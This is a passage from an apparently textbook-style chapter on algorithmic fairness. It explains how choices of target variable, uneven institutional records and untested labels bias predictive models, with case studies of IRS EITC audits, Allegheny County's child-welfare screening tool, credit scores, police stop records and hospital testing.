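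On these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than most taxpayers. But most of the gap is between Black and non-Black claimants. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of non-Black claimants. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the gap was at most about 0.2 percentage points.

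Software automatically selects most audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and it does not use race. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers to the kind of error the IRS looks for.

A claimant can underpay by claiming a credit wrongly or by hiding income. To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer must be related to the child and live with the child for more than half the year, so someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and Black children more often live in families where it is unclear who may claim them. The random audits found mistakes about dependants on roughly 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants'. These mistakes lead to large overpayments of credits, so a model that predicts overclaimed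 credits selects more Black taxpayers.

A claimant can overclaim no more than the maximum credit but can avoid much more tax than that by hiding income. The claimants who underpay most are often people with substantial business earnings who report so little that they appear to qualify for the EITC. A model that predicts total underreported tax puts their returns first, but one that predicts overclaimed credits counts only the credit they received, not the tax they avoided on the income they hid. These claimants are disproportionately non-Black. About 2 percent of non-Black claimants were among the top tenth of those who understated business income, compared with 1 percent of Black claimants, and the difference was wider at the very top.

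The researchers simulated both targets while keeping the audit rate for claimants at its actual level of 1.45 percent. They ranked returns by a model's predictions and, for comparison, by the errors examiners found in the random audits.

| How the agency selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
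| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, but its results closely resemble the second row. Government documents also describe the agency's main programme for selecting these audits as a search for people who do not qualify for the credits they claim. The choice of target does not explain the whole gap, because selecting audits with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would have produced a smaller gap than the actual one. Some of the rest may come from prediction errors that differ by race. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

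The focus on the EITC follows a 1997 political deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement by the Clinton administration. Audits of claimants now make up at least about 40 percent of all individual audits. They are cheap because the IRS conducts 94 percent of them by post. If claimants do not reply, the agency generally refuses the claim, even though they may be entitled to the credit.

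Targeting total underreporting would cost more. An audit costs the IRS about $23 for an ordinary EITC return and $370 for one with substantial business income. The new target would raise the share of audits that fall on returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent, and would increase the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold. The additional tax detected would exceed the additional cost, but the agency has no spare examiners with the right training and would probably have to conduct fewer audits at first. It might save money by requesting business records by mail, an option it announced in 2023 that it planned to study.

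### Whether someone owes tax, or how much

Even after a tax agency has decided which errors matter, it can define the target variable in more than one way. It can predict whether a taxpayer has underpaid (classification) or by how many dollars (regression). Suppose one taxpayer has a 90 percent chance of owing an extra $300 and another has a 40 percent chance of owing an extra $50,000. A classification model ranks the first taxpayer higher, while a regression model ranks the second higher because the expected amounts are $270 and $20,000.

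Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the random audits to compare the two approaches by income instead of race. In those audits, the highest earners were the most likely to have underpaid by more than $200 and underpaid the most on average. Each simulated method selected the top 0.644 percent of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people a year.

| Method | Tax detected per year | Audits that find no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
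|---|---|---|---|
| Simple yes-or-no model, similar to past IRS practice | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Flexible yes-or-no model | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Flexible yes-or-no model with equal detection rates across income groups | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| Flexible dollar model | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The flexible yes-or-no model wasted few audits, but it selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, because its most confident predictions were of small errors by people on low and middle incomes. When the researchers used a standard fairness technique to make the model detect underpayment equally often at every income level, it still selected too few of the highest earners and lost most of its revenue. Predicting the dollar amount of underpayment moved audits towards high earners without any fairness constraint, and raised more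 than three times as much revenue as the flexible yes-or-no model.

Nearly a quarter of the dollar model's audits would find nothing significant, which its revenue figure doesn't show. About 260,000 people a year would go through such an audit, compared with about 40,000 under the flexible yes-or-no model. When Black and colleagues chose audits only by their return per dollar the IRS spent, almost all of them fell on lower-income taxpayers, even when the model predicted dollar amounts. These simulations may also understate how much wealthy people owe, since earlier research found that random audits miss some evasion at high incomes.

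Predicting the dollar value of overclaimed credits would not by itself close the racial gap among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the difference between classification and regression drove that gap. An agency that switched to predicting dollars would still be looking for the errors that Black claimants make more often.

### Searching among defensible targets

Often no single target is clearly right. An employer hiring a salesperson could predict annual sales, how well the person works with colleagues, or customer satisfaction. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how much such choices matter. The method starts with a set of targets that people consider reasonable and a limit on how many people the organisation can select.

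The analyst trains a separate model for each target and puts the predictions on a common scale, since dollars and illnesses cannot simply be added together. For three targets, the combined score for one person is

score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + α₃ŷ₃

where each ŷ is one model's prediction and the weights α are zero or more and add up to one. Setting one weight to one and the others to zero is the same as choosing a single target. An optimisation program then finds the highest and lowest rank that each person could have under any set of weights. Some people make the list whatever the weights, some never do, and for the rest the outcome depends on how the organisation combines the targets. The same method can find the weights that select the most people from a particular group.

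The researchers tried this on a public, partly synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The three targets were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses. Among models that predicted only one target, the share of Black patients in the top 3 percent varied by more than ten percentage points, while most measures of how well the models found costs and illness varied by less than five points. The combination that selected the most Black patients gave a weight of 0.05 to total costs, zero to avoidable costs and 0.95 to chronic illnesses. This was almost the same as predicting chronic illness alone, and in this case most of the benefit came from having a good target available.

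Changing the weights affected the selection of nearly 5 percent of patients. With a single fixed target, switching among models almost as accurate as the best one could change the outcome for only about 1 to 2 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the paper's formulas divide the first by all patients in the sample and the second by those selected. But when the hospital had room for the top 10 percent, more than half of those selected were the same people under every set of weights.

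Some agencies already combine targets. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that ranks homeless people for housing adds the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits within a year. Even equal weights assume that the three events are equally good reasons to house someone. Officials can use the search to see who would gain or lose if they changed the weights, but they must still choose which targets to include, and they may include a distorted one, such as medical costs, because it seems reasonable.

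### A test for distorted labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a poor proxy because they had detailed medical records to compare it with. Teams choosing a label often have no second measure to check it against. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, proposed a test called AEquity to detect signs of distortion in a small sample.

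The test uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The analyst takes people from one group who have the same label, such as Black patients labelled high-risk, and trains the autoencoder on increasingly large samples of their data. From the way its errors shrink, the analyst estimates how many examples the model needs to learn the pattern. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so an increase of one means the model needs twice as many examples. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the groups' values should be close.

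The researchers applied the test to the same three health targets, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. For patients labelled high-risk by total costs, the values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. The difference was also significant for avoidable costs. For active chronic illnesses, the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so there was no clear difference. The test therefore supported the same label as the hospital study, with far fewer patients. Among low-risk patients, however, the groups differed under all three labels.

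This result is promising, but the answer to the problem was already known. A difference in AEquity values shows that a label picks out different kinds of people in the two groups, which can happen even if the label is accurate. In a national health survey, for instance, the test favoured predicting death within five years over death within one year because the racial difference was 0.60 for the first and 1.00 for the second. This does not mean that the survey recorded deaths within one year less accurately. Two groups could also be equally easy for a model to learn even if one was much sicker. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot identify the cause of a difference, and that replacing a distorted label may require expensive work by specialists. The test is most useful for deciding which labels deserve that work.

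### When a new target is a new policy

Changing a target variable can be a change of policy even when it looks like a technical repair. The hospital's managers might say that they wanted to save money, in which case they meant to predict cost and the algorithm worked. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme was partly meant to reduce costs, but point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase other spending, such as on primary care. A manager who cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. The algorithm's stated purpose, however, was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard replacing cost with a better measure of illness is a repair. Even so, the sickest patients are not always those whom extra care helps most, and none of the three targets measures that benefit directly.

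The objection has more force in the tax case. People who wrongly claim a credit have broken the rules, just as people who hide income have, and by official estimates about a quarter of EITC payments are improper. A legislator who wants to protect public confidence in the credit could defend the present target while regretting its racial effect. The alternative, selecting claimants by predicted total underreporting, would also produce a racial disparity. The IRS would audit non-Black claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants, a wider gap than if it selected them by actual underreporting. Elzayn and colleagues describe the choice of which errors to pursue as a policy decision, and note that a full analysis would also have to consider deterrence and the burden on honest taxpayers.

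But the existing target is a policy decision too. Congress sets the rules for the credit and the agency's budget, and it requires the IRS to measure improper payments. It does not require the agency to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors, so keeping the current model is the IRS's choice. A hospital also makes a choice when it predicts cost because cost is in the insurance claims, as did the car-loan company's staff when they settled on a credit score because they could get some of the data.

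Officials can make such choices more openly by publishing the options before picking one, including who each would select, which errors it would miss and what it would cost. This matters most when they use a search like that of Watson-Daniels and colleagues to raise one group's share of places. Choosing the weights then involves deciding who should receive help, and someone with the authority to make that decision should have to defend it. A tax agency has good reason to keep secret some details that people could use to avoid an audit, but it can still say which kinds of error it prioritizes, and why, without revealing how it detects them.

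## Who appears in institutional records and who is missing

A better target variable does not change whose records a model learns from. Institutions create records when they deal with people, such as when a clinic treats a patient, a bank makes a loan or a police officer stops someone. A given institution has long files on some people, short files on others and none on the rest. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, this unevenness affects s, which determines who is in the data, and r, which determines how much of a person's life is recorded.

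### Families who use public services

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. It is one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers only the less serious reports. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

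When a report comes in, the software gathers county records on the children and adults named in it and scores each child from 1 to 20. Staff see only the highest score in the household, or a label in its place. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the software selects an investigation by default, although supervisors regularly override this.

In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe building the tool's second version from 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after reports made between 2010 and 2014. Each record had 451 variables, and the final model kept 126. The data came from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health services and birth records. The first version had also used welfare benefits records, but the team dropped these because the format had changed.

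The model predicts whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The team dropped that prediction partly because custody disputes can lead to repeated calls, and partly because Black children are more over-represented among reports than at any later stage.

The county's behavioral health records cover publicly funded mental health and addiction services. In WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks points out that the county has no data on parents who pay for private drug treatment or counselling. The model therefore treats these parents as if they had never received treatment or counselling.

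Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that callers report 1,000 parents, of whom 100 have had addiction treatment at a public clinic, 100 at a private one, and 800 none. Courts will remove the children of 10 percent of the treated parents and 4 percent of the others. The model correctly predicts 10 percent for parents with a public treatment record. Privately treated and untreated parents look the same in the data, so the model predicts their average, 4.7 percent, for all 900. Its predictions are calibrated for parents with a record and for parents without one, but they understate the risk for privately treated parents by more than half. Publicly treated parents therefore face more suspicion than privately treated parents with the same history, and staff may overlook a child in danger because the parents could afford a private clinic.

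### What auditors found in Allegheny County

The ACLU's audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, used de-identified records and model weights that the county gave the researchers. It mainly covers the version of the model in use in 2021. The researchers counted a household as Black if the county's data listed at least one person on the report as Black.

| Someone in the household has ever had a record of | Black households | Other households |
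|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| The county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

These gaps have different causes. Wealthier families can stay out of public clinic records by paying for private care, but they cannot avoid jail records that way. Jail and probation records depend on where police patrolled and whom prosecutors charged, as well as on what people did. The model no longer used the benefits records in 2021, so the last row describes the county's files rather than the 2021 version of the tool.

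The auditors also found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health record. The record added zero to three points to the score. Three points would take a household from 15 to 18, the level at which the software can select an investigation by default.

The auditors then retrained the model without some of the data and compared the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed than to one who stayed at home. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without the juvenile probation data, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell by less than 0.01 even when they also removed the behavioral health data and every variable that marks a person for having "ever" been in a system.

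Removing the probation data barely changed accuracy as measured by AUC, but the share of families with a probation record who received the high-risk label fell by more than 10 percent. AUC averages over all pairs of children, so it can hide changes near the cut-off, where they affect decisions most.

### The county's defence

Before Allegheny County adopted its child welfare screening tool, call screeners already had access to the same records and were supposed to review them for every report, but they had no efficient way to do so. In its review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Critics sometimes compare the tool with an ideal decision-maker rather than with this earlier practice. The county left race out of the model because it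 did not improve accuracy, but acknowledged that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, may carry institutional racial bias.

The same review cites two studies, which estimated that the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates shrank by 32 percent and 46 percent after the county adopted the tool. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that staff began to treat children with similar scores more equally. It does not show that the scores were fair, because equal treatment does not correct a score that is high partly because the family used public clinics.

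A better test of the scores uses data that do not depend on whether a family is poor. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the reports to records from the children's hospital that most of the county's families use. The odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children labeled high-risk as for the rest. The ratio was 1.41 among Black children and 1.89 among others.

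The score therefore provides some information about physical harm, but less for Black children. One possible explanation is that the records of Black families reflect contact with agencies more than danger. The team also checked cancer, which should be unrelated to the score. They found no clear link across all children, but among non-Black children, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer-related visit (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). For these children, the score may partly reflect general ill health or frequent hospital use.

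By the time of the 2023 ACLU audit, the county was using a third version of the tool, which again included recorded diagnoses of mental and behavioral disorders. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported that the US Justice Department had taken an interest in the tool. According to Youth Today, a county spokesman declined to answer detailed questions about the federal inquiry or criticisms of the data. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use and describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm", although the published methodology describes a prediction of removal.

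### Credit scores and thin files

A short file can hurt a mortgage applicant's chances, unlike in Allegheny County, where a long file can count against a parent. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much less accurate credit scores are for Americans with low incomes and for racial and ethnic minorities. They linked credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with marketing, property and lender data, then checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default in the two years after a mortgage application.

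Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, which is an example of selective labels. The researchers therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90 percent of applicants had at least one other loan. The researchers estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

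The score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. To find out why, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from each credit report.

| Possible reason for the gap | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model does not suit every group | Trained a separate model for each group | Almost no change |
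| The training data contain too few people from one group | Gave the groups equal weight | Almost no change |
| Some kinds of credit file are less informative | Compared people with similar files | Explains 46 to 53 percent of the gap |
| Files omit payday loans | Added payday borrowing and defaults | No reduction |
| Some people's defaults are harder to predict | Compared how often people with clean files went on to default | Suggestive evidence |

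The modelling method therefore explains almost none of the gap, while the contents of the files explain an estimated 46 to 53 percent. For applicants with only one or two credit accounts, the AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have so few accounts. But the estimate also includes two other features that make default harder to predict, a past default and the lack of a mortgage on file, so thin files alone may account for much less. The rest of the gap is mostly among people with no past default, whose first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable.

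A less accurate score is not necessarily too low on average. It pulls a careful lender's estimate towards the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, and N is the variance of the score's error. Suppose the group average is 0, V is 1, and the lender approves anyone with an estimate above 1.2. If an applicant scores 2 and the standard deviation of the error is 0.5, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.6, so the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that credit scores are 2.2 times as noisy for minority applicants. If the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large, w is 0.45 and the same applicant's estimate is 0.9, so the lender refuses. The extra noise helps weak applicants, since it raises the estimate for someone who scores −2 from −1.6 to −0.9.

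In a simulation using a fuller model of mortgage lending, equally precise scores reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half, even with actual differences in default risk unchanged. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders should have approved on economic grounds but had refused.

A fairness constraint would not make predictions about people with thin credit files more precise. Suppose 100 applicants have identical thin files, and 80 of them would repay. If a regulator required the lender to approve half of them, to match its approval rate for everyone else, the lender would have to choose at random. On average, it would make 40 good loans and 10 bad ones, and refuse 40 people who would have repaid. If the regulator required equal error rates instead, the lender could comply by making worse decisions about people with fuller files. Blattner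 and Nelson did not test such constraints, but a model that has only the files must give people with identical files the same score. A constraint therefore cannot identify the 20 who would default, though it can share the errors more evenly between groups, which may be reason enough to adopt one.

### Police records that contain only stops

Police departments usually keep records of the people their officers stop, but not of the people officers notice and leave alone. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that this can hide discrimination in what happens after a stop. Here is a simple case with invented figures:

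| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious conduct | 100, with force on 20 people | 100, with force on 25 people |
| Stops for trivial conduct | None | 100, with force on 5 people |
| Rate of force in the records | 20% | 15% |

For the same serious conduct, officers use force on 25 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. They also stop people in group B for trivial conduct, usually without using force. These stops lower group B's average rate of force, so officers appear in the records to treat group B more gently.

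Suppose that officers also saw 100 people in group A behave in the same trivial way and let them go. Across all 200 encounters with each group, they used force on 10 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B. If they had treated group B as they treated group A, they would have used force on 20 people instead of 30.

To put this more generally, let p be the share of group B's stops that officers would not have made if the person had belonged to group A. The difference in the records is:

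(1 − p) × 25% + p × 5% − 20%

When p is one half, as in the table, the difference is −5 percentage points. If officers stopped both groups only for serious conduct, p would be zero and the difference would be +5 points. So more discrimination in choosing whom to stop makes the use of force look less discriminatory. A model trained on these records to predict which stops will turn violent would rate stops of group A as more dangerous.

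An analyst with this table could compare the serious stops. Real records often include the suspected offence, time and place, but not everything that influenced the officer, such as a vague suspicion or a sense of threat. Knox and colleagues therefore argue that adding control variables often cannot remove the distortion.

"Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing" reanalysed a well-known study by the economist Roland Fryer, using New York City data from 2003 to 2013. A standard analysis implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent.

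These corrections depend on assumptions that police records alone cannot confirm. One is that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person go. Another is that they use force at least as often in stops they would make regardless of race as in stops they make because of it. The researchers also had to take p from earlier research, and Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Corrigendum* later addressed the values of p behind some of their published estimates. The exact size of the correction is therefore less certain than its direction.

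The method also takes as given which people officers encounter. If a department sends more officers to Black neighborhoods, those officers will see and stop more Black residents even if they treat everyone they see alike, and this comparison will not detect that disparity.

### When more data helps

More records of stops would still leave out people whom officers encountered but did not stop. Knox and colleagues show that researchers could measure the overall effect of race on the use of force if they also had the total number of encounters with white and minority civilians in comparable circumstances, including encounters that did not lead to a stop. Population figures are a poor substitute because police often stop people who live elsewhere. Since researchers need only totals, a department could count encounters without keeping files on the people its officers did not stop.

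In health care, collecting more data may mean reaching people who seldom see a doctor. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* (Ji and Wang, 2026) argues that training data for pregnancy models can over-represent wealthier, urban and insured patients who attend care regularly. Missed visits, late first appointments and fewer tests can then be signs of poverty, and a model may treat poor access to care as a biological risk. The paper bases this argument on existing literature and does not measure how many people such datasets leave out. If it is right, a low-income mother could have a long file in a county's welfare system and a short one at a hospital, so one model could misjudge her because it has many records about her and another because it has few.

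*Integrating health equity in artificial intelligence for public health in Canada* (Ghanem, Moraleja and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 sources and found that available datasets often leave out Indigenous and racialised people, among others. Many datasets also lack details such as income and disability, which makes it harder to check how a model performs for different groups. Fear that institutions will misuse the data deters people from taking part in data collection, so an agency that wants to fill these gaps may first have to limit how else it can use the records.

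Additional data helps most when it covers people or events missing from existing records, or when it separates people whose files look the same. A source that seems relevant can fail to do either. Blattner and Nelson tested payday-loan records and found that they would have given lenders more information about the borrowing of people in financial difficulty, but the gap in accuracy would have remained. An agency can run a similar test before permanently adding a source by comparing the model's accuracy for each group with and without it.

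An agency can make uneven records more even by using less data. Allegheny County could try to obtain mental health records from private clinics, but this would put more families under observation and might discourage some parents from seeking treatment. Or it could stop using the records from public clinics. In the version of the county's family screening tool that the ACLU's auditors tested, dropping those records would have lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

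## Labels that record an institution's attention rather than the outcome

A model's labels can be incomplete even if its records cover everyone. A hospital records a diagnosis only if a patient is ill and a doctor looks for the illness. Police record an arrest only if they learn of an offence and find a suspect, and a tax agency records a violation only if an examiner opens the return. A group can therefore have more recorded events either because more events occur in it or because an institution looks at it more closely.

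An institution can change how closely it watches people while their behaviour stays the same. Black and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2019 the IRS lost 15 percent of the examiners who audit by post, but 25 to 40 percent of those who audit in person, a method it uses more for people with high incomes. High earners could therefore have had fewer violations recorded by the end of that decade without becoming more honest.

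### What a missing test does to a label

Suppose a hospital has a perfectly accurate test for an illness and marks everyone it has not tested as healthy. Then, for any group:

recorded rate = true rate × share of true cases tested

Suppose a hospital records untested people as healthy. If 10 percent of people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 80 percent of the sick people in group A but only 50 percent of those in group B, the recorded illness rates are 8 percent and 5 percent. Testing healthy people doesn't change these rates, because the hospital would have recorded them as healthy anyway.

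| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who are ill | 100 | 100 |
| People recorded as ill | 80 | 50 |
| Apparent false alarms from a model that flags exactly the people who are ill | 20 | 50 |

Testing a model against the same records cannot reveal the error. A model that predicts 8 percent for group A and 5 percent for group B will look perfectly calibrated, while one that correctly identifies every sick person will look worse. An evaluator might even conclude that the second model is biased against group B, since half of the people it flags in that group will appear to be false positives.

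*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that purely observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. To find out, researchers may need to design a separate study or ask experts to re-examine individual cases.

The same difficulty affects models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined four of them. Whether a patient returns depends on insurance, the resources of local hospitals and willingness to seek care, as well as on health. Wang and colleagues found no validation study that compared the models' performance for Black and white patients. Even that comparison would have missed people who needed to return but did not.

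### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Medical researchers often mark untested patients as healthy when they build models. Some definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, require a laboratory test, so an untested patient cannot count as having it. Researchers could train only on patients with test results, but the model might then work only for the small share whom doctors choose to test.

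Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when this practice makes a model less accurate for one group than for another. They use "disparate censorship" for a difference in overall testing rates between groups. "Undertesting" means that doctors are less likely to test members of one group than members of the other who have the same risk. If P₀(t | r) and P₁(t | r) are the probabilities that doctors test a person with risk r in groups 0 and 1, they undertest group 1 when

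∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0

Doctors may have good reason to test an older, sicker group more often, so disparate censorship can occur without undertesting. Undertesting can also occur when testing rates are equal, since a sicker group may need more tests than it gets. Undertesting distorts the labels only if it causes doctors to miss people who are ill.

The researchers measured how well a model ranks patients by risk. They compared the AUC within each group and how often the model ranks a sick member of one group above a healthy member of the other. A performance gap is a difference between the groups on either measure.

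| How the groups differ | Example | When undertesting can create a performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same features and the same risk | An idealised case | Never |
| Their features differ, but people with the same features have the same risk | High blood pressure is more common in one group | Doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases |
| Their features are alike, but the same features imply different risks | Heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women and men | Doctors miss cases because they look for the wrong signs in one group |

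No gap arises when the model can't infer a patient's group from the features. In the example with equal true rates, it would predict the average recorded rate of 6.5 percent for everyone. This would be too low by the same amount for both groups, even though doctors had missed more sick people in group B. Chang and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because features such as income or past use of health care usually differ between groups.

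When groups have different features, undertesting the higher-risk group hides more cases than undertesting the lower-risk group, because most of the sick people are in the higher-risk group. When the same features imply different risks in different groups, doctors can miss cases without creating a gap if the patients they miss are always those at lowest risk, because the model can still learn to rank patients correctly by risk. It learns the wrong ranking if, for example, doctors look for typically male symptoms in women and so miss some women at high risk.

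These results rely on strong assumptions, including that the features perfectly separate sick people from healthy ones and that doctors test everyone above a fixed level of risk. Chang and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew each patient's true condition. They gave each simulated patient ten features, trained models on 2,000 patients and tested them on 20,000. The performance gap grew as they increased undertesting in the higher-risk group. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. In the simulations where the same features implied different risks for the two groups, the gap widened as either the difference in risk or the undertesting increased. The simulations support the reasoning but cannot show how large the gaps are in real hospitals.

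### How unequal testing is in two hospitals

Chang and colleagues then looked for disparate censorship in the records of about 418,000 admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Many researchers use these records to build medical models. Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive seven of nine common tests. They had a complete blood count in 68.2 percent of admissions, compared with 73.7 percent for white patients. For blood cultures, which can reveal an infection, the rates were 13.0 percent for Black patients and 15.2 percent for white patients. The researchers did not adjust these rates for age or illness, so the differences do not establish that Black patients were undertested.

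A follow-up study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), examined emergency visits at the Boston hospital and at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. To make the comparison fairer, it paired each Black patient, where possible, with a white patient of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, this reduced the racial gap in blood count testing from 9.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

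| Test | White rate minus Black rate, Boston | White rate minus Black rate, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin, a marker of heart damage | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Most of the original gap in blood count testing therefore reflected differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency. Black patients were more likely than similar white patients to have a troponin test. Nurses may assign urgency scores unequally, but the results were similar when the researchers matched patients without them.

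The remaining gaps are small but may matter for tests that few patients receive. In Boston, 9.5 percent of the matched Black patients had a blood culture, compared with 10.3 percent of the white patients, or about 8 percent fewer. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, the records would understate infections among Black patients by about 8 percent relative to white patients. The true figure is probably lower, since doctors tend to skip testing the least suspicious cases. It is unclear from the study whether doctors tested Black patients too little or white patients too much. Extra tests on healthy white patients would waste money but not distort the labels.

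### Correcting for tests that nobody ordered

If the hospital in the invented example knew what share of sick people its doctors tested, it could correct the recorded rates by division. Dividing 8 percent by 0.8 and 5 percent by 0.5 gives 10 percent in both cases. Hospitals do not know these shares, so any correction has to estimate them or use assumptions instead.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, proposed a correction that works in stages. They first train a model of the illness on tested patients only, and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of receiving a test. They then replace the automatic "healthy" label of each untested patient with the first model's estimate of the patient's risk. Finally they retrain the first model, update the estimates, and repeat until the results settle. At each round, the model minimises the total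 over all patients of

L(q, ŷ) + q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

where L measures prediction error, q is the current label or estimate, ŷ is the model's new prediction, ỹ is the recorded label and t̂ is the chance of a test. The product ŷ × t̂ is the predicted chance that the hospital will record the illness. For untested patients, the second term lowers the predicted risk most where tests are common and hardly at all where they are rare. This raises the relative ranking of people whom doctors seldom test.

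Chang and Wiens tried the method on simulated patients, a quarter of whom were tested. Patients in the group with the lower rate of illness were twice as likely to be tested. The median AUC was 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy, 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. But at similar levels of accuracy, the new method's performance usually differed less between groups than that of the model trained only on tested patients. Among the most accurate models, the two were about equal in this respect.

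They also used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90 percent of whom had received a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true, then hid some to imitate biased testing. With some diagnoses hidden, the median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternative methods had smaller gaps between groups, though one of those was less accurate than guessing.

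The method assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk whatever their group, which is false for heart attacks if women and men have different symptoms. It also cannot learn about types of patients doctors never test. A hospital that used the method might not be able to detect either problem from its records. Dataset builders can at least warn users, and *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that they highlight labels that depend on individuals' discretion.

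### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

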